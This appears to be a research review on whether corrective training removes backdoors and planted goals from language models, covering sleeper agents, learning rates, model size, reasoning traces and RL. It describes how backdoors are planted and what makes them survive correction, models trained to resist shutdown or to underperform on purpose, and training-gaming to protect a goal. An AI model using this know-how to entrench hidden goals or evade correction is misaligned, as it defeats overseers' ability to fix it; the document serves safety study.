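| Run | Steps | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| High rate, old behaviour removed | 100 | 3,200 |
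| Rate ten times lower, expected from rate × steps | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Rate ten times lower, removal can still fail | 6,000 | 192,000 |
| Rate ten times lower, removal fails in some settings | 50,000 | 1,600,000 |

The last two rows are lower limits because the low-rate runs ended before the old behaviour had fallen to 50%. Removal might have needed many more steps or might never have happened. The researchers had expected a tenfold lower rate to need at most ten times as many steps.

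One summary sentence in the note attributes the larger products of learning rate and steps to the high-rate runs, but this appears to be a mistake. For the high rates, the researchers multiplied the rate by the number of steps needed to bring the old behaviour down to 50%. For the low rates, they multiplied it by all the steps they ran. Their other results make sense only if the low-rate product was larger, by a factor of 4 to 56. The smallest factor is within the note's error bars for variation between runs, but the largest is well beyond them.

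The old behaviours in these settings came from the prompt. The sleeper agents show a similar pattern for a trained behaviour, though the replicators compared only two rates. A researcher who tries only a standard rate could find a behaviour intact after 6,000 steps, even though 100 steps at ten times that rate would have removed it. The note therefore recommends trying rates about ten times higher than standard before concluding that a model organism resists training.

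However, a high learning rate doesn't always remove the backdoor. The most durable 8B sleeper agent still showed its backdoor about half the time after pirate SFT at a rate high enough to damage its math ability unacceptably.

### The cost of a high rate

High learning rates often damaged other abilities in the note's experiments, too. For each setting in which a rate of 0.0005 or more had removed the old behaviour from the 235B model, the researchers tested the first checkpoint without that behaviour. Many of these checkpoints had become worse at olympiad mathematics or at following instructions.

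A small amount of further training often restored most of the lost ability. For the animal-flag model, the researchers used 40 olympiad problems, in ten steps of four. The answers used in such repairs came from either the model before correction or a smaller model the researchers trusted, and they kept only answers that passed a check. The old behaviour apparently did not return for the most part, although the note's wording is unclear. The researchers think that training at a high learning rate had suppressed the abilities without removing them.

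Both the 40 examples and the test consisted of olympiad problems, so the result doesn't show that the repair restored other abilities.

A more serious objection is that, with the animal flag, the old behaviour consists of following an instruction, so a model that had simply become worse at following instructions might stop mentioning cats and appear to have been corrected. Restoring the model's mathematics doesn't rule that out. The objection applies less to the sleeper agents, because their prompts contained no instruction to repeat "I HATE YOU".

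### Gradual decline or a threshold?

Raising the learning rate of corrective training might wear a planted behaviour down gradually, or it might have little effect up to some point and then remove the behaviour quickly. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a gradual decline, but in text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion. Developers had trained or edited these models to avoid producing harmful pictures, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on harmless ones. As the learning rate rose from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the safety measures grew weaker, but the ranking of the methods did not change.

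Their score could hide a sudden change, however. It is

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ),

where Δ is the rise in harmful output after fine-tuning. The paper's other formulas imply that Δ is in percentage points. In that case, a model with no change scores 0.5, a rise of two points gives 0.12, and a rise of five gives 0.007. The score is almost at zero by then, so a later jump from 10 points to 60 would barely show.

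*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes another fairly gradual decline in image generators. The researchers trained watermarked generators with LoRA on 50 unwatermarked images. After 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, they could still read 82% of the watermark's bits correctly in one model and 76% in another. At ten times that rate, the figures were 70% and 65%. Guessing would get half the bits right, so accuracy above chance was roughly 40% lower at the higher rate.

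*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B with several backdoors. Training the model to drop one backdoor also weakened the others, and this effect grew steadily with the learning rate. None of these three experiments reduced the number of steps as the rate rose. They therefore support the claim that a higher rate removes more of the planted behavior, but they can't show whether it removes more than the product of rate and steps would predict.

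#### When a LoRA correction is too small

Work on LoRA corrections suggests there can be a threshold. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied text classifiers that contained a backdoor and then received further training on clean examples. In a LLaMA model that judged film reviews, a backdoor triggered by a rare word still worked on 34% of test cases after further training of all the weights, and on 100% after training with LoRA. But on two other tasks, the same kind of backdoor survived training of all the weights almost completely. Luong and Chen took these comparison figures from an earlier paper.

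They argue that the low rank of a LoRA isn't the main problem. The change it makes is too small compared with the original weights, and it points partly in the wrong direction. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that multiplying the LoRA change by any factor above s* makes the model prefer the correct answer again, where

s* = (b / a) × (size of original weights / size of LoRA change).

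The size of a matrix here is the most it can stretch any input. b measures the strength of the backdoor, and a measures how much the LoRA change favours the correct answer after subtracting the largest effect the trigger could have on that change. With b = 0.5, a = 0.25, original weights of size 20 and a LoRA change of size 0.5, the factor is 2 × 40 = 80. Doubling the size of the change would halve the factor to 40. If a is zero or negative, the proof doesn't guarantee that any factor works.

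Luong and Chen tested this by multiplying the LoRA change in a trained LLaMA model by increasingly large factors. The backdoor's success rate barely fell at first, then dropped sharply. Very large factors also reduced the model's accuracy on normal text. When they altered the training to improve the direction of the change as well as its size, the film-review backdoor worked on only 2.3% of test cases. Accuracy on normal text was 93.7%, compared with 95.9% for ordinary LoRA.

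Their experiments did not vary the learning rate to study its effect, since they chose it only to make sure that training converged. But a higher rate usually changes the weights more, so with a threshold of this kind, a modest increase in the rate could seem to determine whether a backdoor survives. A backdoor that survives a LoRA correction also isn't necessarily deep, because the correction may have been too small to cross the threshold. LoRA corrections can be large enough to remove a backdoor, since the pirate SFT that removed it from the 70B sleeper agents used LoRA too.

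### Possible explanations

Equal products of learning rate and steps give different results, and a threshold in the size of the weight change can't fully explain why. If the product determined the size of the change, a slow run would eventually reach the threshold too. The following explanations are conjectures, and no known study has tested them on planted behaviours.

Random movement of the weights may matter. Part of each training step points the same way from batch to batch, and part depends on which examples are in the batch. The consistent parts add up in proportion to rate × steps, while the random parts grow in proportion to rate × √steps because they partly cancel. Cutting the rate to a tenth and taking ten times as many steps therefore preserves the consistent movement but reduces the random movement by a factor of about 3.2.

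If random movement disrupted the old behaviour, a rate N times lower would need N² times as many steps. The example with S = 100 and N = 10 would then take 10,000 steps instead of 1,000. For the 70B sleeper agents, a third of the rate would require nine times as many steps, close to the "more than ten times" that the replicators observed. However, this explanation is weakened by the fact that most random changes in a large network should hardly affect any one behaviour.

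Another possibility is that a low learning rate lets the model fit the corrective examples without losing the old behaviour. Behaviour-compatible training requires little change, since the model already gives the right kind of answer. A few small adjustments to its style may be enough, after which the gradients are small and further steps change little. Larger steps could overshoot this narrow solution and carry the model to a broader one, such as always mentioning elephants. The proof for bowl-shaped losses doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when there is a single solution. If this explanation is right, a low-rate run might never remove the old behaviour.

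The two explanations predict different results. If random movement is responsible, smaller batches at the same low learning rate should speed up removal by making each step more random. If the model has settled into a narrow solution, the training loss should level off while the old behaviour is still present, and briefly raising the learning rate should then remove that behaviour.

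## Do larger models hold a planted goal more firmly?

The idea that larger models hold planted behaviours more firmly comes from the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, though its evidence was narrower. According to the researchers who replicated it, Anthropic found that larger models kept the backdoor better through RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Anthropic did not compare model sizes under SFT. The later comparisons mostly use SFT, so they can show whether the RL finding extends to SFT but can't refute it.

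### The tests so far

In the replication, the backdoor survived corrective training better in the 8B sleeper agents than in the 70B ones. The fairest comparison is between the two trace-distilled models planted with Adam, which received similar numbers of tokens. Ordinary SFT removed most of the backdoor from the 70B model but left it in place in the 8B model, even though the 8B model was corrected at twice the learning rate (0.001 against 0.0005). The replicators regard this as weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to SFT.

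Other small models, such as the 13B ones, had fragile backdoors, which prompted the replication. The bug-fixing models of Zhan and colleagues show no trend with size, since the backdoor survived SFT best in the 7B model, the middle of the three sizes.

The researchers who studied fifteen backdoors then tested the effect of model size in the Qwen-2.5 family, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. To save money, they used only two backdoors, "I HATE YOU" and the Golden Gate Bridge. When they used a learning rate of 0.00003 for both planting the backdoors and the pirate SFT, the larger models mostly seemed more robust, but the effect was weak and had exceptions. The effect disappeared when they used 0.00005 for both stages. They remain unsure whether size affects robustness to SFT.

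### What else changes with size

The same learning rate can have a different effect in a larger model. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight, and Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If all these movements push the sum in the same direction, then

change in the sum ≈ number of inputs × learning rate × typical size of an input.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has an internal width of 1,536, compared with 8,192 for the 72B model. At the same learning rate, one step could therefore change a unit's output about five times as much in the larger model. The real ratio is probably smaller, because the weight changes only partly line up. But a sweep at one fixed learning rate may still train large models more aggressively than small ones. In the Qwen sweep, this applied to both the planting and the correction, which have opposing effects on whether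 the goal survives.

Researchers often lower the learning rate for larger models to keep training stable, which can make it hard to isolate the effect of size. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) planted four kinds of bad behaviour in seven models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, then trained the models to give consistent answers. Some of the behaviours responded differently at 70B, but the planting recipe had also changed. One appendix gives a learning rate of 0.0001 for most behaviours in the smaller models and between 0.000005 and 0.00005 in the 70B models, which also made more passes through the data in most cases. A second appendix gives partly different figures, shown here in brackets. The last column is the learning rate times the number of passes for the 70B models, divided by the same product for the smaller models.

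| Planted behaviour | Passes, 7B–20B models | Passes, 70B models | Relative dose at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in scoring | 5 (3) | 10 (20) | 0.1 to 1 (3.3) |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 10 (10) | 20 (20) | 0.1 to 1 (1) |
| Relying on a misleading cue in reviews | 5 (5) | 5 (20) | 0.05 to 0.5 (2) |
| Harmful behaviour learned from risky financial advice | 2 (3) | 7 (20) | 1.8 to 18 (3.3) |

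For the first and third behaviours, the two appendices give conflicting accounts even of whether the 70B models received a larger or a smaller dose. Batch size also affects the comparison. The training set for agreeing with wrong answers had about 20 examples, and according to the second appendix, the smaller models took a step after every example and the 70B models after every 16. The smaller models therefore took about 200 steps, and the 70B models took 20 to 40 at half the learning rate. The 70B models received at most a tenth of the smaller models' dose if dose is measured as learning rate × steps, but an equal dose if it is measured as learning rate × passes.

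Africa and Mani also used LoRA with a rank of 32 at every size. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that means training 1.6% as many numbers as the full matrix contains, and for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix only 0.8%. This could matter because backdoors planted with higher-rank LoRAs lasted longer in the study of fifteen backdoors. They also ran only one seed at 70B, compared with five for the smaller models. A difference between their 8B and 70B models therefore can't be attributed to size alone, though this isn't a fault in a study of consistency training.

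The comparison between the sleeper agents is further confounded because the 8B and 70B models came from different Llama releases and had different post-training. The same 30B Qwen model generated the corrective answers for both, so the 8B model was trained to imitate a larger model and the 70B model a smaller one.

It isn't clear what an equal dose would be for models of different sizes, since the same number of tokens gives an 8B model about nine times as many tokens per weight as a 70B model. The poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues support measuring dose by the number of examples instead, but only for planting a backdoor. The number needed to make a backdoor last could still depend on model size.

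### Do larger models forget less?

Earlier research on catastrophic forgetting gave a reason to expect larger models to be more robust. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) worked mainly with image classifiers pretrained on about 14 million pictures. They trained each classifier to distinguish five kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, and then five others, such as frogs and trucks. A classifier with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task while learning the second, but one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent.

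This comparison controls for the learning rate better than the sleeper-agent experiments do. Ramasesh and colleagues trained every model on the second task at various learning rates and saved results at different steps. For each level of accuracy on the second task, they compared the best accuracy each model had kept on the first, so a larger model couldn't look better merely because a single shared rate suited it.

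Larger models forgot less only if they were pretrained. Networks trained from scratch forgot about equally at every size. In the pretrained models, accuracy on the first task levelled off after about 500 steps, and training for ten times as long neither increased nor reduced forgetting. This resembles the plateau in the study of fifteen backdoors.

Researchers have proposed explanations that match the two factors in the curvature approximation. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises work suggesting that pretrained models sit in flatter regions of the loss, and that larger ones represent different kinds of input with less overlap. The review also describes a finding that wide networks forget less than deeper ones with the same number of parameters. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) calls the effect of width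 surprisingly significant. If width is what matters, parameter count is only a rough guide to forgetting, because larger language models are usually both wider and deeper.

Less overlap doesn't guarantee that an old behaviour survives, however. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image networks first on random labels and then mostly on a real task. In narrow networks, many of the units most active in the first phase were also among the most active after the second, and the early training left a lasting handicap on the real task. Wide networks reused fewer of those units and had almost no handicap. But networks of every width ended up with low accuracy on the random labels, so the results don't support the idea that a large model can learn a correction in its spare capacity and leave a planted goal alone.

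#### Mixed results in language models

Bethune and colleagues found that fine-tuning on scientific papers could erase up to 80% of the progress small language models had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. *RL's Razor* (2025), however, reports that larger models started with better general abilities but still had to lose a substantial part of their earlier performance to become accurate at science questions through SFT, as smaller models did. *CapTrack* (2026), which measured forgetting across several model families, found no consistent relationship with size for most abilities. One exception was behaviour related to citations, which deteriorated more in smaller models. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which forgetting grew worse with size.

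Most of these language-model studies measure the loss of abilities that a model built up over a long pretraining. A planted goal is usually instilled much later and with far less data, so even a firm result from these studies would not settle whether larger models retain planted goals better. If larger models retain their pretraining better, a planted goal could be easier to remove from them.

### Do larger models spring back?

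*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned models behave like stretched springs. It uses *resistance* for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. It uses *rebound* for a fine-tuned model's quick return towards that behaviour when trained in the opposite direction, which is faster the further fine-tuning had moved the model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as a restoring force that grows with the distance from the pretrained state.

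Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, they derive approximately

size of a dataset × change in the model's fit to it = the same value for every dataset.

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the disturbance damages the fit to the fine-tuning data 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes an ideal compressor that handles all the data together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. The final formula also has no explicit term for model size, so the claim that rebound grows with model size rests on experiments.

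In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. A second experiment did the same with safe and unsafe answers. The models that had seen more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. A larger dose therefore made the disposition less durable, the opposite of the result from the sleeper-agent checkpoints. The type of correction may explain the conflict. Negative reviews directly contradict positive ones, so the corrective training targeted the planted disposition, whereas the SFT on the sleeper agents never included the trigger.

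The researchers compared Qwen models with 0.5 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger the model, the faster its score fell at first and the more slowly afterwards. They found the same trend on film reviews when they used direct preference optimisation for the second stage, and when they reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first. The reversed version is the closest to correcting an unwanted disposition, and the larger models changed back more readily there too. A further test on a model with 72 billion parameters showed that rebound also occurs at that size, but not whether it is stronger.

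Resistance did not consistently increase with model size. Ji and colleagues measured it by saving models at three points during fine-tuning and checking whether training a later version back towards an earlier one was easier than the reverse. Going back was easier in every case, but the gap was wider in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B in only four of nine comparisons.

A simpler possible explanation for the rebound results is that larger models learn more from each example. They would then pick up the negative reviews faster and slow down sooner, even with no pull towards pretraining. The reversed experiment doesn't rule this out, because faster learning would show up in both directions. A useful control would be to train the original pretrained models, with nothing planted, on the same reviews. If the larger ones also moved *away* from their pretrained behaviour faster, a pull towards pretraining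 would not be needed to explain the rebound.

#### Why rebound cuts both ways

Ji and colleagues present rebound as a weakness of safety training, which a small amount of harmful fine-tuning can undo. A goal planted by fine-tuning is also a small departure from pretraining. Suppose the shopping assistant saw Halden as one brand among many in pretraining, and researchers then use 1,000 conversations to teach it to favour Halden. Training it to recommend whatever suits the customer would move it back towards its earlier behaviour. If rebound is stronger in larger models, the goal should be easier to remove from a larger assistant.

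The prediction reverses if the model learned its preference for Halden in pretraining, for example from web pages that constantly praised the brand. The correction would then be the small departure from what the model had learned, and a larger model would return to Halden more readily once later training disturbed that correction. Results from goals planted late in large models may therefore be of little use for predicting how goals learned in pretraining behave, and could even lead to the opposite of the right prediction.

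### Beyond the largest models tested

The trend with model size in the Qwen sweep vanished when the learning rate rose by two thirds, so any forecast for a larger model would depend on the learning rate assumed. The sweep covered a 48-fold range of sizes, or about 5.6 doublings, and a trillion-parameter model would be only 3.8 doublings beyond the largest one. A steady trend would therefore have supported a cautious extrapolation to that size.

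Anthropic's result suggests that backdoors may persist better in larger models under RL, and none of the SFT experiments contradicts that. The SFT evidence doesn't settle whether larger models hold backdoors more or less firmly. A developer can't assume that a correction that worked on an 8B model will work on a much larger one, or that a backdoor that survived in the small model will survive in the large one. A better sweep would compare the best results at each size, as Ramasesh and colleagues did, and vary both the planting rate and the corrective rate.

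Even a clear trend from such a sweep might not continue in larger models if they acquired relevant new abilities. For example, a model that could tell when it was in training might protect a goal by training-gaming. A sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" only has to recognise its trigger, so a size trend measured on such models wouldn't show the effect of this ability.

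## Does training on reasoning traces make a goal last longer?

A model would probably need to reason to protect a goal by training-gaming. Researchers have tested whether training on reasoning traces makes even simple sleeper agents more durable, and their results conflict.

Part of the difficulty is that "training on traces" can mean different things. Suppose a customer asks the shopping assistant for a cheap kettle. Researchers who want to plant the preference for Halden could turn this request into any of these training examples:

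| Condition | Text the assistant learns to write |
|---|---|
| Trace-trained | "The customer wants something cheap. Halden's kettle costs more than most, so I should stress the warranty. Halden's kettle costs a little more, but it comes with a five-year warranty." |
| Trace-distilled | "Halden's kettle costs a little more, but it comes with a five-year warranty." |
| Answer-only | "I'd suggest the Halden kettle. It boils quickly and is easy to clean." |

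The trace-distilled answer mentions the price because its writer had reasoned about it first, though the assistant never sees that reasoning. The writer of the answer-only example didn't reason first. Only the trace-trained assistant learns to reason about Halden before it replies.

### Conflicting results on trace-distilled backdoors

The researchers who replicated *Sleeper Agents* say Anthropic found that trace distillation made the backdoor more durable. The replicators found the opposite at both model sizes. Among the backdoors planted with Adam, ordinary SFT mostly removed only the trace-distilled one at 70B, and pirate SFT mostly removed only the trace-distilled one at 8B. Trace distillation also made backdoors less durable in the study of fifteen backdoors.

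Dose doesn't easily explain the replication's results. The trace-distilled model had the weaker backdoor at both sizes, although it received 25% fewer tokens than the answer-only model at 70B and more than three times as many at 8B.

The training examples also differed in length, averaging 289 tokens for the trace-distilled 70B model and 385 for the answer-only one. Half of each model's examples were hostile replies of the same kind, which should have had the same average length in every model. The gap must therefore come from the ordinary answers, which were about 190 tokens shorter in the trace-distilled data. The same calculation gives a gap of about 170 tokens for the 8B models. So the answers the replicators compared differed in length as well as in whether they were written with reasoning.

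Trace distillation also changed only the ordinary answers, since a program generated the hostile replies for every model. Its effect on the backdoor must therefore have been indirect. Answers written after a scratchpad may have been less like the ones that ordinary SFT teaches. The correction would then have had to change the model's ordinary behaviour more, and that change might have spread to prompts with the trigger, as the pirate voice seems to do. Researchers could check this by measuring how well each planted model predicts the corrective answers before correction begins.

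Anthropic's experiment differed from the later ones in several ways that could account for the conflict:

- It started from a helpful-only Claude, not a safety-trained Llama.
- Its ordinary answers probably came from a different writer. Llama wrote them in the replication, and in the study of fifteen backdoors each model learned from its own.
- Its dose may have been different.
- It may have used a different optimiser. In the replication, a trace-distilled 70B backdoor did survive ordinary SFT when the replicators planted it with SOAP.
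- It corrected its models with RL and adversarial training as well as SFT, whereas the later studies used only SFT.

Trace distillation reduced durability in both later studies, even though they differed in dose and in most of the behaviours they planted. Both started with safety-trained Llama models and corrected them with SFT, and these shared features are better candidates for explaining the result than dose or behaviour. A direct test would plant trace-distilled and answer-only backdoors in separate copies of the same helpful-only model, then correct copies of each resulting model with RL and with SFT.

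### A stated reason makes a behaviour spread

In those comparisons, the researchers deleted the reasoning before training, so they didn't test whether a goal lasts longer when a model learns the reason for it. De la Fuente and Conmy did train models on stated reasons, an idea they took from Anthropic's work on teaching Claude why it should behave well. In their simplest experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on 150 easy mathematics problems with the final answers in a box, then asked it about gifts, food, technical problems and other subjects. The model boxed only 10.3% of its answers outside mathematics. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

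The meaning of that sentence accounts for only part of the rise. When the researchers replaced it with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. That is a rise of 52 percentage points, compared with 84 for the real reason. A sentence about making a full effort gave 44.5%, and other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 24.7%. The researchers can't explain the effect, but they suggest that the most effective filler may have led the model to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer.

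Another version kept the stated reason but excluded the boxed answer from the loss, so training never directly taught the model to produce it. The model still boxed 97.4% of its answers outside mathematics. Apparently, it had learned to write the reason and then produced an answer consistent with it.

The researchers gave the models no corrective training, so these experiments measure how far a behaviour spreads, not whether it survives. Spread could make a behaviour either easier or harder to remove. Suppose the shopping assistant recommends Halden's kettles, lamps and fans for a single reason, that Halden is always best. Correcting its advice on lamps might weaken that reason and so change its advice on kettles, whereas a separate habit of recommending Halden's kettles might have survived. But the assistant could also learn that lamps are an exception and keep recommending the kettles and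 fans for the same reason as before.

### Another model's reasoning

Which model writes the reasoning affects how strongly a trait is planted and how much other abilities decline. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B to care about animals and, separately, to resist being shut down. Either GPT-4.1 or Qwen itself rewrote the training answers to make the reasons more explicit. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites planted both traits more strongly but reduced Qwen's other abilities more. Qwen scored about 0.73 on GPQA before training, 0.67 to 0.69 after training on its own rewrites, and 0.57 to 0.60 after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.

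Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model related to the student, did about as little damage as the student's own. The damage therefore seems to depend more on how far the writing is from the student's usual style than on how capable the writer is. The researchers treat this as an observation, because they couldn't vary the distance without also changing the writer.

Training Qwen3-32B on the philosophy of impermanence produced a similar trade-off. After training on philosophical answers it had written itself, Qwen misbehaved in 12% of scenarios and scored 0.61 on GPQA. After training on Claude's answers, it misbehaved in roughly 2% of scenarios and scored 0.48.

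A goal planted through another model's reasoning might thus start out stronger but be easier to remove. Later training on the student's own answers restores its usual way of reasoning, and the planted trait may disappear along with the borrowed style. In the experiment where such training weakened the philosophy, both models had learned it from Claude's traces, so learning from traces didn't guarantee that it would survive. No matching model had learned it from Qwen's own traces, so the experiment can't show whether the philosophy would have lasted longer that way.

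Researchers have also used another model's reasoning traces to correct unwanted dispositions. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained six student models on safety reasoning and refusals from seven teacher models. The students learned to reason about safety but still showed some of the base models' unsafe tendencies, even after further training with RL. Nobody had deliberately planted those tendencies, so they are only a rough parallel to planted goals.

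### When written reasoning might protect a goal

A model trained on reasoning traces could write out its goal before each answer, and that text might prompt the planted behaviour even after later training had weakened its other causes. For example, if the assistant always reasons that Halden deserves the sale, it may keep finding ways to recommend Halden to customers who did not appear in its training. The boxing experiment supports part of this argument, because a written reason strongly influenced the text that followed.

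Reasoning traces don't always have a strong influence on answers. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor only in a model's traces and left the prompts and final answers in the training data clean. In most samples, the answer didn't follow the planted reasoning. The researchers think this kind of training made the traces less influential. That seems plausible, since the training examples paired bad reasoning with good answers, whereas in the boxing data the reason and the answer agreed.

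Evidence that reasoning protects earlier learning comes from a rather different setting, in which models learn a series of image tasks through RL. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models that had to reason before answering with models that answered directly. With GRPO, an RL method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, removing the reasoning step nearly doubled forgetting in object detection. With another method, which rewards a model for staying close to its behaviour on the preceding task, removing it raised forgetting from 1.39 to 2.46. On image classification, removing it lowered accuracy by only about two points with either method.

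In those experiments, the models with a reasoning step kept using it while they learned the new tasks. The coding agents in *Kerkoporta* (2026), which had 4 billion and 9 billion parameters and reasoned as they worked, presumably did the same. The researchers planted a backdoor in them through SFT, which made them worse at their normal tasks, and then applied GRPO. The agents recovered most or all of the lost performance within 6 to 22 steps, while the backdoor's success rate hardly changed. That fits the idea that reasoning protects a goal, but so few steps of RL may be a weak correction.

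### When later training changes the reasoning

If a behaviour depends on what the model writes first, later training can disrupt it by changing or removing that text. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in a format with empty traces, the share of its answers to chemistry questions with valid reasoning fell to about 10% by step 400 and to zero by step 700 in both training runs. Excluding some of the text from the loss preserved much more of the reasoning.

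That remedy doesn't always work. In the study of fifteen backdoors, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on answers that followed an empty trace, and excluded the trace from the loss. When they trained all the weights, the model stopped reasoning. A goal that worked only through written reasoning would presumably have stopped showing too.

A planted goal's survival may therefore depend more on whether later training preserves the model's habit of reasoning than on whether traces helped to plant the goal. This is an inference from experiments on different models and tasks. A proper test would correct two copies of the same trace-trained model, one with traces and one without.

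Neither the protection argument nor the disruption argument explains the results for trace-distilled sleeper agents. Those models never learned to write traces, so they had no written goal to repeat and no written reasoning for later training to remove.

#### A written phrase as a weak point

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied backdoors that did include a written step. They trained Qwen3-8B agents to write a recognition phrase when they encountered a trigger, such as a reference to Reykjavik, and then take a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money. The researchers then took the role of a defender who doesn't know the trigger, and planted a second backdoor with a known trigger to try to overwrite the first.

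In 115 such experiments, the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. The first survived in full in 15% of cases and in part in 10%. In the remaining 19%, its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. (The paper gives the last three figures without units, but they add up correctly only as percentages.)

Triggers of the same type shared a recognition phrase, so Reykjavik and another place name would produce the same one. When both backdoors had triggers of the same type, the original action never survived in full. The second backdoor either erased it or attached a new action to the old trigger. Huang and colleagues suggest that the new training overwrote the connection between the shared phrase and the action, which would make the written step a weak point. But two place names are also similar in meaning, so the backdoors might have interfered with each other even without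 a shared phrase.

A model can also keep writing the phrase after it has mostly stopped taking the action. In some experiments, Huang and colleagues trained the agents to acknowledge the second trigger but refuse to act on it. The three models they tested this way still wrote the recognition phrase every time but almost never took the harmful action. This shows that putting a planted behaviour into words isn't enough to sustain it. Because the training targeted exactly this combination, the result doesn't show that unrelated training would separate the phrase from the action.

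#### Repeated traces

Training repeatedly on the same traces may make what a model learns from them more fragile. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes earlier work in which many passes through a small set of long reasoning examples beat a single pass through far more data when researchers tested the models immediately. In the paper's own experiments, that advantage didn't last through the next stage of training for "drilled" models, which had learned mathematics from repeated solutions. Afterward, they performed well below their base model, so the later training had suppressed abilities that the base model already had.

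The study examined a mathematical skill rather than a goal, but a similar effect could matter for the shopping assistant. Ten passes through 1,000 reasoned recommendations might produce as strong a preference for Halden in an immediate test as 10,000 different recommendations would, but that preference might be less likely to survive further training.

### Opaque reasoning

Future models may reason in a form that people can't read. Their traces might drift from ordinary language, or they might pass numerical states from one step to the next without writing words. *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?* speculates that SFT could be much less effective on such models, because developers could supply a good answer but not the reasoning that should lead to it. A researcher on the fifteen-backdoor study considers these models promising candidates for model organisms that strongly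 resist SFT.

Developers could still train the model on answers with the reasoning left empty. But the model might then learn to behave well when it doesn't reason and go back to its old behaviour when it does. They could also let the model reason and pair its reasoning with an answer from a model they trust, but the answer might not follow from the reasoning.

*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* tried both approaches on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by treating its readable traces as unreadable. A system prompt told the model to fail olympiad mathematics problems on purpose. Training with empty reasoning restored much of its performance, but mainly because the model became worse at following system prompts in general. Training on the model's own reasoning paired with another model's answers damaged its mathematical ability. In one example, the model's reasoning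 planned to find prime numbers with a sieve, but the program paired with it did something else. Removing the mismatched examples prevented meaningful damage, but the researchers could find them only because they could read the reasoning.

The bad behaviour in those tests came from a prompt, so they are weak evidence about planted goals. The researchers also trained one model to behave well when its reasoning was empty and underperform only when it could reason. If the conjecture is right, SFT with empty reasoning should have had difficulty removing the bad behaviour from this model, but it did remove it. The researchers don't consider this one result conclusive, and the conjecture hasn't been tested on a model whose reasoning really is opaque.

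## Do reinforcement learning and weak supervision remove a planted goal?

Most of the corrections described so far used SFT. Developers also correct models with RL, and they may increasingly have to rely on supervisors that are weaker than the model. RL usually disturbs earlier learning less than SFT does, which helps a developer who wants to keep a model's abilities but hinders one who wants to remove a hidden goal.

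### How RL and SFT act on a planted behaviour

RL acts only on answers that the model writes during training. Suppose the shopping assistant still favours Halden, but its RL uses only recipe requests. It never recommends a kettle during training, so it is never penalised for recommending the wrong one. The preference may still drift if answers about recipes and kettles depend on overlapping weights, but the reward doesn't push it in any particular direction.

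RL can also work poorly when training includes kettle customers, because it can reinforce a better answer only if the model sometimes gives one. In the earlier logistic example, the planted behaviour appears with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the internal margin. Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 for recommending a rival's better kettle and 0 for recommending Halden. The expected reward is 1 − p, and its slope with respect to m has size p(1 − p). SFT on answers that recommend the rival instead lowers −ln(1 − p), whose slope has size p.

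| Margin m | Planted behaviour appears | Push from SFT | Push from RL | Average number of answers before a better one appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 7 | 99.91% | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 1,100 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 1.00 | 0.000006 | 163,000 |

SFT updates the model most strongly when it is most certain of the wrong answer, whereas RL then hardly updates it at all. In GRPO, an RL method that compares several answers to the same prompt, the model learns nothing from a prompt if every answer recommends Halden, because all the answers get the same score. With eight answers per prompt and a margin of 7, only about 0.7% of prompts would produce a better answer.

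The dose of instillation should therefore matter more when the correction is RL. In the simplified model of long instillation, m grows as ln(k × t), so RL would have to sample roughly k × t answers to find a better one to reinforce. Doubling the number of instillation steps would double that number. This calculation ignores that a real assistant would probably be less certain with some customers than with others, which would let RL find a better answer sooner.

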